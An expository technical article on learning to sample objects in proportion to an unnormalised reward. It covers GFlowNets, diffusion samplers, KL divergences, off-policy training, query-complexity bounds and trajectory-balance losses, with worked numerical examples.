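# Learning to sample from an unnormalised reward, and why off-policy training can miss the target

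## What it means to sample in proportion to a reward

Sampling in proportion to a reward means producing objects at random, each with probability proportional to the score a reward function gives it. For example, if the only possible objects are A, B and C, with scores 6, 3 and 1, the scores add up to 10, so the sampler should produce A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1.

Each object x has a non-negative score, its reward R(x). The partition function, Z, is the sum of the rewards over all objects, and the target distribution gives each x the probability R(x)/Z. The reward is "unnormalised" because its values have the right proportions but do not add up to one.

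With three objects, finding Z takes one line of arithmetic. In the cases that people care about, we can compute R(x) for any single x, but there are too many objects to add up. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, worked with a space of molecules that has up to 10^16 states. A computer that scored a million of them every second would need about three hundred years to finish. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, gives counts for directed acyclic graphs, the loop-free diagrams of arrows that statisticians use to record how variables depend on one another. There are about 10^18 of them on ten nodes and about 10^72 on twenty. We can still compute the ratio of two probabilities without knowing Z, so we know that A is twice as likely as B.

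### Sampling and maximising

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards, usually aims instead for the highest expected reward. In the small case, the policy that achieves this always produces A, never B or C, and earns 6 per object. A sampler that matches the target perfectly earns an average of only 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

If B's reward also rose to 6, sampling in proportion to reward would make A and B equally likely. Maximising expected reward would not require this, because every mixture of A and B would have the same expected reward. In practice, reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few of many similarly good outcomes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the objective itself, rather than to the common explanations of weak exploration or weak regularisation.

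We can adjust the balance between the two aims by raising every reward to a power β before normalising, and a larger β makes the target more selective. With β = 2, the three rewards become 36, 9 and 1, and the target probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With β = 4, which Bengio and colleagues used in some of their molecule runs, A has 94% of the probability and C has less than 0.1%. So a sampler that concentrates on A may be working as intended, but it has failed if the target itself is not concentrated there.

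In larger spaces, this problem is called mode collapse. The sampler gives little or no probability to some of the target's modes, which are regions of high reward separated from each other by low reward. The standard toy example, also from the 2021 molecule paper, is a grid where the reward is high near the corners and close to zero everywhere else. A grid with n dimensions therefore has 2^n modes. With four dimensions and eight cells to a side, there are 16 modes among 4,096 cells. A sampler that has found only one corner could still produce only high-reward cells.

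### What such samplers are for

Chemists want B and C as well as A because the reward is often only an approximation. In the molecule experiments, it came from a neural network that predicted how strongly a molecule would bind to a certain protein. That prediction approximated a docking simulation, which itself approximates a laboratory test. If the network is wrong about A, a batch of molecules similar to A is wasted. Bengio and colleagues compared their sampler with PPO, a common reward-maximising algorithm, and with MARS, a method that searches by small random changes. Among the best thousand molecules from each, the average pairwise similarity (on a scale where 1 means the same chemical fingerprint) was 0.44 for their sampler, 0.62 for PPO and 0.59 for MARS. Their sampler also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular cores with a predicted score above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.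 These results show variety among molecules with high predicted scores, but they don't establish that the sampler produced molecules in the right proportions.

Bayesian statistics needs the proportions themselves. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it. That product can serve as the reward, and Z is then the overall probability of the data, the part that is hard to compute. In Deleu's work, the hypotheses are graphs of cause and effect. Several graphs can explain the same limited data equally well but imply different causal conclusions, so picking one arbitrarily could lead to a dangerous decision.

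The same structure appears in the study of rare behaviour in language models. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) starts from a language model and an unwanted behaviour, such as profanity. If a response shows the behaviour, its reward is the probability that the model would write it. Otherwise, its reward is zero. Z is then the frequency of the behaviour, which ranges from about one response in ten to one in 100,000 in the paper's tasks.

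In physics and chemistry the reward is e^(−U(x)), where U(x) is the energy of a configuration x, and the target is the Boltzmann distribution. *WASABI* (Salazar, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) explains that averages over samples from this distribution give the probability that a protein folds, or show which phase of a material is most stable. The classical method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from some configuration and changes it a little at a time. It needs only ratios of rewards, so Z cancels. But the chain seldom moves between modes when the configurations separating them are very unlikely. Each step may also require a slow quantum-mechanical calculation of the energy. A learned sampler does this computation during training, and can then produce independent samples quickly.

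### Building an object in steps

A table of 10^16 probabilities is too large to store, so these samplers build each object through a sequence of random choices. A policy gives the probability of each possible next step from any partly built object. A trajectory is one complete sequence of choices, from the empty start to a finished object.

Suppose the sampler in the small case first goes left or right. From the left it can finish A or B, and from the right it can finish B or C, so two of the four trajectories end in B. The probability of an object is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that lead to it. Suppose the policy goes left with probability 0.75. From the left it finishes A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and from the right it finishes B with probability 0.6 and C with 0.4. A then has probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and C has 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. B gets 0.15 from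 each side, for a total of 0.3, so the policy matches the target exactly.

An easy mistake is to sample each *trajectory* in proportion to the reward at its end, which produces B too often. The four trajectories then have weights 6, 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 13, so B has probability 6/13, the same as A, although its reward is half as large. Bengio and colleagues proved that if n(x) trajectories lead to x, this method samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x). For molecules the bias can grow exponentially with size, because a larger molecule can be assembled in many more orders. Even on a flat grid where every step raises one coordinate by one, 3,060 trajectories lead to the cell (14, 4), an example in *GFlowState* (2026), a tool for visualising training.

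Three families of sampler work in steps like these:

- **GFlowNets** (generative flow networks), which the 2021 molecule paper introduced, build discrete objects such as molecules or graphs piece by piece. Training aims to make the probability that flows through the choices match the reward, with a correction for objects that several trajectories reach.
- **Diffusion samplers** work in continuous spaces. They start from random noise and move it through many small steps, each a learned push plus fresh noise. Image generators use the same machinery but learn from examples, whereas Havens, Karrer and Shaul (2026), in *Flow Sampling*, have only the energy function to learn from. (They use "reward" for the *logarithm* of the unnormalised density, so in their convention C would have reward 0.)
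- **Language models** write a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The order is fixed, so each sequence of tokens has exactly one trajectory, a simplification that *GFlowPO* (2026) uses when it trains a language model to write prompts. *FlowRL* (2025) applies proportional sampling to reasoning, in place of the usual maximisation.

### Measuring the distance from the target

Let p be the target distribution and q the distribution of the sampler's finished objects. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability you would have to move to turn q into p.

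The other two measures are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which average the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Both are zero only when q and p agree, and they differ in whose samples do the averaging:

- reverse KL = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), an average over the sampler's output;
- forward KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), an average over samples from the target.

A sampler with probabilities 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 rarely produces C. Its total variation distance from the target is ½ (0.06 + 0.03 + 0.09) = 0.09. With natural logarithms, its reverse KL is 0.66 log 1.1 + 0.33 log 1.1 + 0.01 log 0.1, or about 0.071. Its forward KL is 0.6 log(0.6/0.66) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.33) + 0.1 log 10, or about 0.144. The largest term in the forward KL comes from C, which the target produces ten times as often as the sampler does.

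| Sampler | A | B | C | Total variation | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the target | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly misses C | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| Never produces C | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.105 | infinite |
| Always produces A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.511 | infinite |

The sampler in the third row drops C altogether but is otherwise perfect, and it has a modest reverse KL and an infinite forward KL. A sampler that loses a share m of the target's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a reverse KL of −log(1 − m), so losing half of the target's probability gives a reverse KL of only 0.69. Xun and colleagues therefore use forward KL to measure coverage and reverse KL to measure realism, meaning whether the sampler's output is plausible under the target. They also cap how much any one response can add to the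 forward KL, since otherwise a single missed response could determine the whole score.

Forward KL is more sensitive to missing modes than reverse KL, but it is also harder to estimate. Estimating it directly requires samples from the target, which are usually unavailable. Reverse KL needs only the sampler's own output and the reward. The unknown log Z shifts reverse KL by the same constant for every sampler, so training can reduce it without knowing Z. Salazar and colleagues train their diffusion sampler this way. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". Those labels are a rough guide for a fixed target, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that they are misleading when a KL penalty also helps define the target.

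### Where the training data come from

Training a sampler means adjusting its policy using trajectories. These trajectories come from the training distribution, which can differ from the sampler's own distribution.

Training is on-policy when the trajectories come from the current sampler. It is off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a more random version of the sampler, a different search method, or a replay buffer (a store of earlier trajectories for reuse). It is offline when it uses only a fixed dataset, with no new samples. The training distribution may also shift as the sampler changes. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers this case in its theory.

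If a sampler has learned to go left every time, its on-policy data will contain only A and B, and C's reward will never enter the training. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) points out that regions with negligible probability under the current policy give little training signal even when their reward is high. An offline dataset without C has the same gap, and more training on that dataset won't fill it.

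The usual precaution is to require full support, which means that the training distribution gives every possible trajectory a probability above zero. In their molecule runs, Bengio and colleagues followed the sampler's own policy 95% of the time and chose uniformly among the allowed actions the other 5%. If the sampler that always goes left used this recipe, it would go right in 2.5% of trajectories. With even odds between B and C on that side, C would appear about once in eighty trajectories, which is often enough to learn from. But a mode that lies ten such unlikely choices away would appear only about once in 10^16 trajectories, even though the training distribution has full support.

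The 2021 paper also proved why off-policy data are allowed. If the model is rich enough to represent the right answer, and the training policy has the same support as the ideal sampler, then any policy that minimises the expected loss samples exactly in proportion to the reward, whichever training policy supplied the trajectories. Later GFlowNet losses, known as balance losses, share this property. The choice of training data still matters, however. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that trained GFlowNets often miss modes, and that the loss can look converged while the sampler is badly wrong about modes it has not discovered. Generalising from the modes already found can help only if the modes share some structure. Without it, as Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *GFlowNet Foundations*, a learner has almost no chance of guessing where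 the next mode lies.

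## Why the right step-by-step choices are hard to learn

Suppose building an object takes 20 binary choices, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible objects. One object has a reward of 1,048,575, and every other object has a reward of 1. The other rewards also add up to 1,048,575, so the high-reward object has a probability of exactly one half under the target distribution.

If we draw 10,000 objects uniformly at random, we have about a 1% chance of drawing the valuable one. Even if we never draw the same object twice, we have to check half of all the objects, 524,288, for an even chance of finding it. A cleverer search is no better, because every other object has a reward of 1, including those that differ from the valuable one by a single choice. Until a search finds the valuable object, its results are the same as if every reward were 1. A sampler that fits those results perfectly is uniform,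 and its total variation distance from the target is about 0.5.

This difficulty exists before any learning begins, whatever network or training loss we go on to choose.

### How often an algorithm must query the reward

Computer scientists measure this kind of difficulty by query complexity, the number of points at which an algorithm must evaluate the reward, regardless of how much other computing it does. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, worked out how this number grows for a broad class of continuous targets. They write the reward as e^(−f(x)), where x is a point in d dimensions, and each query returns both f(x) and its gradient. They make only two assumptions. The gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the reward can't have arbitrarily sharp spikes. The average squared distance of a target sample from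 the origin is at most M, so the probability can't lie arbitrarily far out.

They proved that an algorithm that always gets within a total variation distance ε of the target needs (LM/(dε))^Ω(d) queries on some targets in this class, where Ω(d) means at least a constant times d. The theorem covers d ≥ 5, LM ≥ d and ε < 1/32. If LM = 100d and ε = 0.01, then LM/(dε) is 10,000, and the theorem's explicit formula gives a lower bound of about 7 × 10^14 queries in 21 dimensions and about 10^31 in 41. They also found an algorithm whose query count has the same form, so only the constant in the exponent remains open.

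The proof uses a continuous version of the hidden object. He and Zhang start from a bell-shaped distribution with a flat ring around it, and mark out many small, non-overlapping balls on the ring. They then raise the density inside one ball, adding about 9ε to its probability. Everywhere else the values and gradients of f stay the same, so a query that misses the raised ball can rule out at most one other ball. Two targets with different raised balls are more than 4ε apart, so no single output distribution can be within ε of both. The smoothness assumption sets a minimum size for the balls, but the number that fit on the ring still grows exponentially with the dimension.

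Finding the highest reward can be even harder than sampling. If the hidden object among the million had a reward of 1,000, it would hold only 0.1% of the target. The uniform sampler would then be within 0.001 of the target, but finding the best object would take as long as before. In the continuous case, a ball that hides a fixed share of the probability needs a radius of about √(d/L), whereas a ball that hides a maximum needs a radius of only about √(1/L), so many more of the smaller balls fit. He and Zhang found that when LM is proportional to d, optimisation in the worst case takes d^Θ(d) times as many queries as sampling, where d^Θ(d) means d raised to a multiple of d. Optimisation here means getting close to the global maximum, which is much harder than finding a good solution, as reward-maximising training usually does.

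These statements are about the hardest target in the class. A reward for molecules may be far easier to sample from, but only if it has some property that makes it easier.

### Targets with a single peak

A target is log-concave when f is convex. It then has a single peak, and the gradient at any point gives information about where the rest of the probability lies. Sampling from these targets takes far fewer queries, and the count depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of f.

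Chewi, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2023), in *Query lower bounds for log-concave sampling*, showed that about √κ log d queries are necessary and sufficient for Gaussians, the simplest case, when the dimension d is large enough relative to κ. OpenAI proved in 2026 that for log-concave targets in general, the number of queries can grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of d. The result, which Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subpolynomial-Query Proximal Sampling Beyond Log-Concavity*, assumes a known peak, κ = 2 and a total variation distance of 0.1. Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, then proved that the number must grow faster than any power of log d, so these targets are harder than Gaussians.

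With κ and the accuracy fixed, the number of queries needed to find the peak of such a target doesn't depend on the dimension. So sampling is harder than optimisation when there is one peak, even though it is easier in He and Zhang's worst case.

### What extra knowledge can change

Gradients alone don't remove the need for exponentially many queries, since He and Zhang's bound already covers samplers that use them. On the flat ring, no slope leads to the raised ball. Knowing one mode isn't always enough either. Guo and colleagues studied targets that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, a weaker condition than log-concavity that allows several modes. They proved that knowing one stationary point, even a strict local minimum of f, doesn't guarantee any query bound that holds across all such targets.

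Additional structure in the target can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Improved sampling algorithms and functional inequalities for non-log-concave distributions*, studied the path of distributions produced by gradually shrinking samples from the target towards the origin and adding Gaussian noise until only noise is left. If every distribution along this path is smooth, and not just the target, the query count becomes polynomial in d. But this condition is hard to verify for a given target, and He and Zhang constructed smooth targets that violate it badly.

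| What we know about the target | Queries as the dimension d grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed κ | proportional to log d |
| Log-concave, κ = 2, known peak | more than any power of log d, less than any positive power of d |
| Smooth along the whole noising path, with fixed smoothness | at most polynomial in d |
| Smooth, with LM/d fixed | exponential in d |

Discrete objects can have helpful structure too. Suppose there are again 20 binary choices, but the reward is now 2^m, where m is the number of choices that match a secret string. The best object has a reward of 1,048,576, almost the same as the hidden object's reward. This time 21 queries are enough to learn the entire target. We score any object, then flip each of its 20 choices in turn and note whether the reward doubles or halves. The correct sampler picks the matching option with probability 2/3 at every step.

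A neural network that treats the choices as independent could learn this target from a few examples and be right about objects it had never produced. The same network would be wrong about the hidden object, because after seeing 10,000 rewards of 1 it would predict that the next reward is also 1. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) notes that GFlowNets lose their supposed advantage over MCMC when the reward has no learnable pattern.

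### The first choice depends on everything below it

Building an object in steps adds another difficulty, because the sampler has to choose a branch before it is clear where the branch leads. If the choices form a tree, so that each object has only one trajectory, we can work out the right probabilities exactly.

Let F(s) be the sum of the rewards of all finished objects that can still grow out of a partly built object s. This is the state flow. At the empty start it equals Z, and at a finished object x it equals R(x). A correct sampler produces each object with probability R(x)/Z, and it passes through s exactly when it ends at one of the objects below s. So it passes through s with probability F(s)/Z. If s′ is one of the next steps from s, the probability of choosing it must be

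P(s′ | s) = (F(s′)/Z) / (F(s)/Z) = F(s′)/F(s).

Multiplying these ratios along a trajectory cancels every intermediate F and leaves R(x)/Z, which confirms the result. So the correct probability of a branch is proportional to the total reward below it, and the first choice already requires summing the rewards of all the objects below each branch. The same problem arises when we train a language model to sample in proportion to a reward, because the right probability for its first token depends on the reward of every text that begins with that token.

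Suppose the valuable object in the hidden-object case lies in the left branch. The total reward is 1,048,575 + 524,287 = 1,572,862 in the left branch and 524,288 in the right, so the sampler should go left with probability 0.75. The next two correct choices have probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.90, the later ones are nearly certain, and the product of all 20 probabilities is one half. A sampler that has never seen the object uses 0.5 at every step, so all 20 of its probabilities on the path to the object are wrong. If we sampled 10,000 objects from the left branch, we would most likely get an average reward of 1 and estimate the branch's total at 524,288, a third of its true value.

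When several trajectories lead to the same object, we also have to decide how much of its reward to count towards each. A backward policy sets these shares by assigning a probability to each step of taking the finished object apart. In the earlier example with rewards 6, 3 and 1, the sampler can reach B, whose reward is 3, from either side. If we split B's reward evenly, the left branch has a flow of 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 and the right has 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the sampler goes left with probability 0.75. If we count all of B's reward on the left, the flows are 9 and 1, and the probability of going left is 0.9. Both splits give the right distribution of finished objects, as long as the later choices match the split.

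### How errors at early steps spread

Small errors in the choices multiply. Suppose ten binary choices lead to 1,024 objects with equal rewards. The sampler should go left with probability 0.5 at every choice, but it does so with probability 0.55. It then produces the leftmost object 2.6 times as often as it should, and the rightmost only 0.35 times as often.

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, derived bounds on the damage from a single error in the flow. They take a tree in which each state has g branches, the depth is h, and all rewards are equal. The correct total flow is F. They then add an excess δ to one of the first branches and let it run down to the objects below in any proportions. The total variation distance from the target lies between

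(1 − 1/g) · δ/(F + δ) and (1 − 1/g^h) · δ/(F + δ).

With g = 2, h = 10 and a reward of 1 for each object, F is 1,024 and each first branch should carry 512. Suppose the left branch carries 768, an excess of 256. The sampler then goes left with probability 768/1,280 = 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the excess spreads evenly over the 512 objects on the left, the total variation distance is 0.10, the lower bound. If it all goes to one object, the sampler produces that object about 20% of the time, and the distance is 0.1998, the upper bound.

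da Silva and colleagues conclude that errors near the start can do more harm than errors near the end. This needs some care, because their more general bound has the same upper limit for an excess of 256 wherever it enters this tree. The difference comes from how much flow there is to get wrong. An estimate that is 50% too high at the first branch adds 256 and shifts the distribution by at least 0.10, while one that is 50% too high at a single finished object adds only 0.5 and shifts it by less than 0.0005.

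This suggests that treating all steps alike in training may be wasteful. da Silva and colleagues changed a loss that compares the flow on the two sides of each step, giving less weight to steps that can lead to many finished objects so that no step would dominate. The sampler then approached the target faster on sets and evolutionary trees, the two tasks where early steps had dominated the loss. It did about as well as before on sequences and grids.

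### When the network can't tell two choices apart

Some errors remain however much data the sampler gets. Many of the objects people want to sample, including molecules, are graphs, and the policy is often a graph neural network. Such a network keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it using the lists of the node's neighbours. If every node has three neighbours and nothing else distinguishes the nodes, their lists start out identical to one another and remain so after every update. The policy must then give equal probability to every new edge it could add, even though different edges can produce different graphs.

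In one of da Silva and colleagues' examples, two such choices lead to objects with rewards 4 and 8. The correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, but the network can only give 1/2 to each. They proved that if the choices form a tree and a network of this kind can't distinguish two steps with different total rewards below them, no setting of its weights will match the target exactly. They also tested four cases with eight-node graphs and rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard sampler stayed at even odds throughout training, with an error of 0.4.

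The proposed remedy lets the policy look ahead by giving it a description of the graph that each choice would produce. With this addition, the sampler learned the right probabilities in all four cases. The remedy works only if the network can distinguish the resulting graphs, and it requires extra computation for every possible next step. It isn't needed when the finished objects are trees and the sampler builds them by adding one edge at a time, because an ordinary graph network can then approximate any target.

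### One reward for many choices

The reward usually arrives only when the object is complete. If a molecule takes twenty steps to build and scores well, the learner has to adjust all twenty choices using that one score, without knowing which of them mattered. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that GFlowNets face a further version of this problem. The part of an object that earned the reward may never have been a partly built object by itself. Suppose a sampler builds strings by adding letters at either end, and ABCDEF scores well because it contains CDE. If the sampler started with A and added the other letters on the right, it passed through AB and ABC, but never through CDE alone. An update on this trajectory makes the sampler more likely to start with A, but doesn't directly make it more likely to build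 CDE first, which would be a good start for many other high-reward strings.

Shen and colleagues analysed this for two strings of length n, with equal rewards, that share an important part of length k. If the backward policy removes a letter from either end with equal probability, the expected flow through the shared part is 2/(n − k) times the flow through all the other parts of that length in one string. For strings of 12 letters that share four, this ratio is a quarter. In a simplified model of training with a learned backward policy, they found that the sampler uses trajectories with high flow more often, and each use raises their flow further. Both solutions can still be exactly right once training is complete. The problem arises earlier, when the sampler has been trained on only some of the objects and would benefit from favouring the parts worth reusing.

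Their experiments suggest that finding the objects is only part of the difficulty. One task had 65,536 possible DNA strings, with laboratory measurements of protein binding as the reward. The standard sampler drew 800,000 strings in training, more than twelve times the number that exist, but its average reward levelled off at 98% of the target's average. On another binding task, with 1,048,576 strings, it reached only 78%. Shen and colleagues also cite the 2021 molecule sampler, where log sampling probability rose by only 0.58 for each unit rise in log reward. An object with ten times the reward therefore appeared about four times as often, instead of ten times.

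To improve credit assignment, they used the objects seen so far to find parts that tend to occur with high rewards, and guided flow through those parts. Combined with replay of high-reward objects and a policy that takes the next state as an input, this method reached the target's average on the smaller DNA task after about 4,600 rounds, while the standard sampler had not reached it after 50,000. On the larger DNA task, the same combination did worse than the standard sampler, at 73%. They suggest that this guidance can overfit, and that its benefit depends on how much of the reward comes from reusable parts.

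## Losses that accept training data from any source

Training can reduce reverse KL without knowing Z, but the gradient of reverse KL (which determines how training adjusts the network's weights) is an average over the sampler's own output. Averaging over off-policy data instead uses the wrong distribution.

The textbook correction is importance sampling. It weights each trajectory by its probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the training distribution. The weighted average then has the right expected value, as long as the training distribution can produce every trajectory the sampler can.

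### The cost of reweighting

Suppose each trajectory has 20 binary choices. The sampler picks the first option with probability 0.9, but the training data come from fair coin flips. Choosing the first option multiplies a trajectory's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and choosing the second multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After one step, the mean weight is ½(1.8 + 0.2) = 1 and the mean squared weight is ½(1.8² + 0.2²) = 1.64. After 20 steps, the mean weight is still 1, but the mean squared weight is 1.64^20, or about 20,000.

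As a rule of thumb, the useful number of samples is the actual number divided by the mean squared weight, so 20,000 coin-flip trajectories are about as useful as one trajectory from the sampler. A typical coin-flip trajectory chooses each option ten times and has a weight of 0.00004. Only one in 5,000 chooses the first option 18 or more times, but on average these carry 68% of the total weight. Most trajectories therefore barely affect the sampler, and a rare one changes it a lot.

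Rescaling the weights within each batch makes this less erratic, but *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Malkin, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) notes that it also biases the result when the batch is finite.

### Trajectory balance

GFlowNet losses avoid these weights by using an equation that has to hold for each trajectory separately. Let P_F(τ) be the product of the sampler's probabilities along a trajectory τ that ends at x. Let P_B(τ | x) be the product of the backward policy's probabilities along the same trajectory, which is the share of x's reward assigned to τ. With Ẑ as a learned estimate of Z, the trajectory balance condition is

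Ẑ · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x).

The left side is the flow that the sampler sends along τ, and the right side is the flow that should go there. The trajectory balance loss, which Malkin and other GFlowNet researchers introduced in 2022, is the squared difference of their logarithms:

L_TB(τ) = ( log [ Ẑ · P_F(τ) / (R(x) · P_B(τ | x)) ] )².

Training adjusts the sampler and Ẑ together, and can either adjust the backward policy too or leave it fixed. The reward must be positive because the loss takes its logarithm.

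If this loss is zero for every trajectory, the sampler matches the target. To prove this, we sum the zero-loss condition over all trajectories that end at the same object x. The P_F terms sum to q(x), the probability that the sampler produces x. The P_B terms sum to 1, because the backward policy splits x's reward among those trajectories. This gives Ẑ · q(x) = R(x). The probabilities q(x) sum to 1 over all objects, so Ẑ = Σ R(x) = Z, and therefore q(x) = R(x)/Z.

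We can check this on the earlier case with rewards 6, 3 and 1, splitting B's reward evenly between its two trajectories. The correct sampler goes left with probability 0.75 and then finishes A with probability 0.8. With Ẑ = 10, the flow to A is 10 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 6, which equals A's reward, and the flows along the other three trajectories also match their shares of the reward. If the sampler went left with probability 0.5 and made the same later choices, the flow to A would be 4, for a loss of (log(4/6))² = 0.16. Both trajectories on the right would carry twice the correct flow, for a loss of (log 2)² = 0.48 each.

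None of these calculations depends on how often a trajectory appears in the data. Changing the data changes how often training corrects each trajectory, but not the correct flow.

### Balance over shorter stretches

Trajectory balance compares flows over a whole trajectory. Detailed balance does so for a single step from s to s′, using a learned state flow F:

F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) · P_B(s | s′), with F(x) = R(x) for finished objects.

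If the detailed balance condition holds at every step, multiplying the equations along a trajectory cancels every intermediate F. This leaves the trajectory balance condition with Ẑ = F(s₀), where s₀ is the empty starting state. So zero detailed balance loss everywhere also guarantees that the policy samples from the target distribution.

The original 2021 loss, flow matching, learns a flow for each step instead. It compares the total flow into each partly built object with the total flow out, and the total flow into each finished object with its reward. When these agree, dividing a step's flow by the total flow through the object it leaves gives P_F, and dividing by the total flow through the object it reaches gives P_B. P_F and P_B then satisfy detailed balance, so the same proof applies. The drawback is that each evaluation must sum the flows of every step into and out of an object.

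Detailed balance passes information from the reward back to the early choices slowly. In the small case, suppose the estimated flow is 5 on each side, when it should be 7.5 on the left and 2.5 on the right. A sampler that goes left with probability 0.5 then has zero loss on its first step, even though the correct probability is 0.75. The later steps have nonzero loss, but training has to correct the estimated flows before it can correct the first choice.

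Trajectory balance corrects the first choice directly, but its updates are noisier. Suppose the sampler goes left with the correct probability, 0.75, but then picks A or B with even odds. Both trajectories carry a flow of 3.75, but the one to A should carry 6 and the one that reaches B from the left should carry 1.5. Training on the trajectory to A raises the probability of going left, and training on the one to B lowers it, even though that probability was already correct.

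Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Their subtrajectory balance loss applies the same condition to every stretch of a trajectory, from any state s_i to any later state s_j:

F(s_i) · P_F(s_i → … → s_j) = F(s_j) · P_B(s_i → … → s_j | s_j).

A trajectory of 20 steps has 210 contiguous stretches of one or more steps. The loss weights a stretch of k steps in proportion to λ^k. As λ approaches zero, only single steps count, which gives detailed balance, and as λ grows without limit, only the whole trajectory counts. The extra computation is small because the networks process each state once and the 210 comparisons only add up their outputs. Across two synthetic and four real-world domains, Madan and colleagues found that this loss sped up convergence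 and allowed training on longer trajectories with sparser rewards.

### Estimating log Z from the batch

When trajectory balance holds, the ratio R(x) · P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ) equals Z for every trajectory, so we can estimate Z from a batch instead of learning Ẑ. VarGrad, also called the log-variance loss, uses the batch average of the logarithm of this ratio as log Z and trains the sampler to reduce the logarithm's variance across the batch.

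For the sampler that goes left with probability 0.5, the ratio is 15 for both trajectories on the left and 5 for both on the right. In a batch with one of each, the average logarithm is 2.16, so the estimate of Z is 8.7, while the true value is 10. The variance of the logarithms is 0.30, and it falls to zero when the sampler is correct.

VarGrad avoids training a separate estimate of Z, which could lag behind the sampler. This helps most with language models, where each prompt has its own Z and a batch of responses to one prompt provides an estimate immediately. But VarGrad needs several trajectories for every Z, and it compares them only with one another. If a batch contains only left-hand trajectories, every ratio is 15, so the loss is zero even though the sampler is wrong. A learned Ẑ of 10, which carries information over from earlier batches, would make the loss positive.

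### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee that minimising these losses gives the target has three conditions, and only one of them is about the data.

The training distribution must have full support. *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) and *Avoid What You Know* (2026) both assume this. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) requires only that the data cover everything the target can produce, which is enough when Z is known but not when training has to learn it. Suppose C's reward were 0 and C never appeared in the data. A sampler that produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have zero loss on A and B with Ẑ = 10, even though the true Z would be 9 and the sampler should never produce C.

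The model must also be able to reach zero loss. The graph network that couldn't tell two choices apart can't. When some error is unavoidable, the training distribution determines which trajectories it affects most, because trajectories that appear more often count for more in the average loss.

Finally, the optimisation has to reach zero loss, and it may not, even if some setting of the parameters would achieve it. In their 2026 theory of GFlowNet training, Hu and colleagues split the error into a part the gradient can reduce and a remainder that no small change in the weights can reduce. The remainder is zero if the model is a table with its own entry for each flow or choice, but it may not be zero for a neural network.

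Hu and colleagues also derived how fast training converges. With a fixed training distribution that covers the errors well, and step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, the bound on the loss falls as 1/T after T steps, down to a level set by the remainder. The bound on the sum of the forward and reverse KL falls only as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The same rates hold when the training distribution changes with the sampler, if the changes don't undo too much of each step's progress. If a separate rule updates the backward policy, its changes must shrink as fast as t^(−3/2) to keep these rates. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

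### The link with reverse KL

Although trajectory balance accepts any data, on the sampler's own output it is closely tied to reverse KL. Let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the sampler's weights. The gradient of the reverse KL between the sampler's trajectories and the target's is the average, over τ drawn from the sampler, of

log [ P_F(τ) / (R(x) · P_B(τ | x)) ] · ∇log P_F(τ).

Half the gradient of the trajectory balance loss on one trajectory is

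( log Ẑ + log [ P_F(τ) / (R(x) · P_B(τ | x)) ] ) · ∇log P_F(τ).

The two gradients differ only in the log Ẑ term. The average of ∇log P_F(τ) over the sampler's output is Σ P_F(τ) · ∇log P_F(τ) = Σ ∇P_F(τ), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The log Ẑ term therefore averages to zero, and the two expected gradients are equal, as Malkin and colleagues proved in 2022. The KL between trajectories is at least as large as the KL between finished objects, so reducing the first to zero also reduces the second to zero.

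The result treats the sampled trajectories as fixed data, so it leaves out how changing the sampler would change which trajectories appear. It also applies only to the sampler's weights. Fawkes and Hartford showed that the backward policy's expected gradient on the same on-policy data doesn't generally correspond to a valid divergence.

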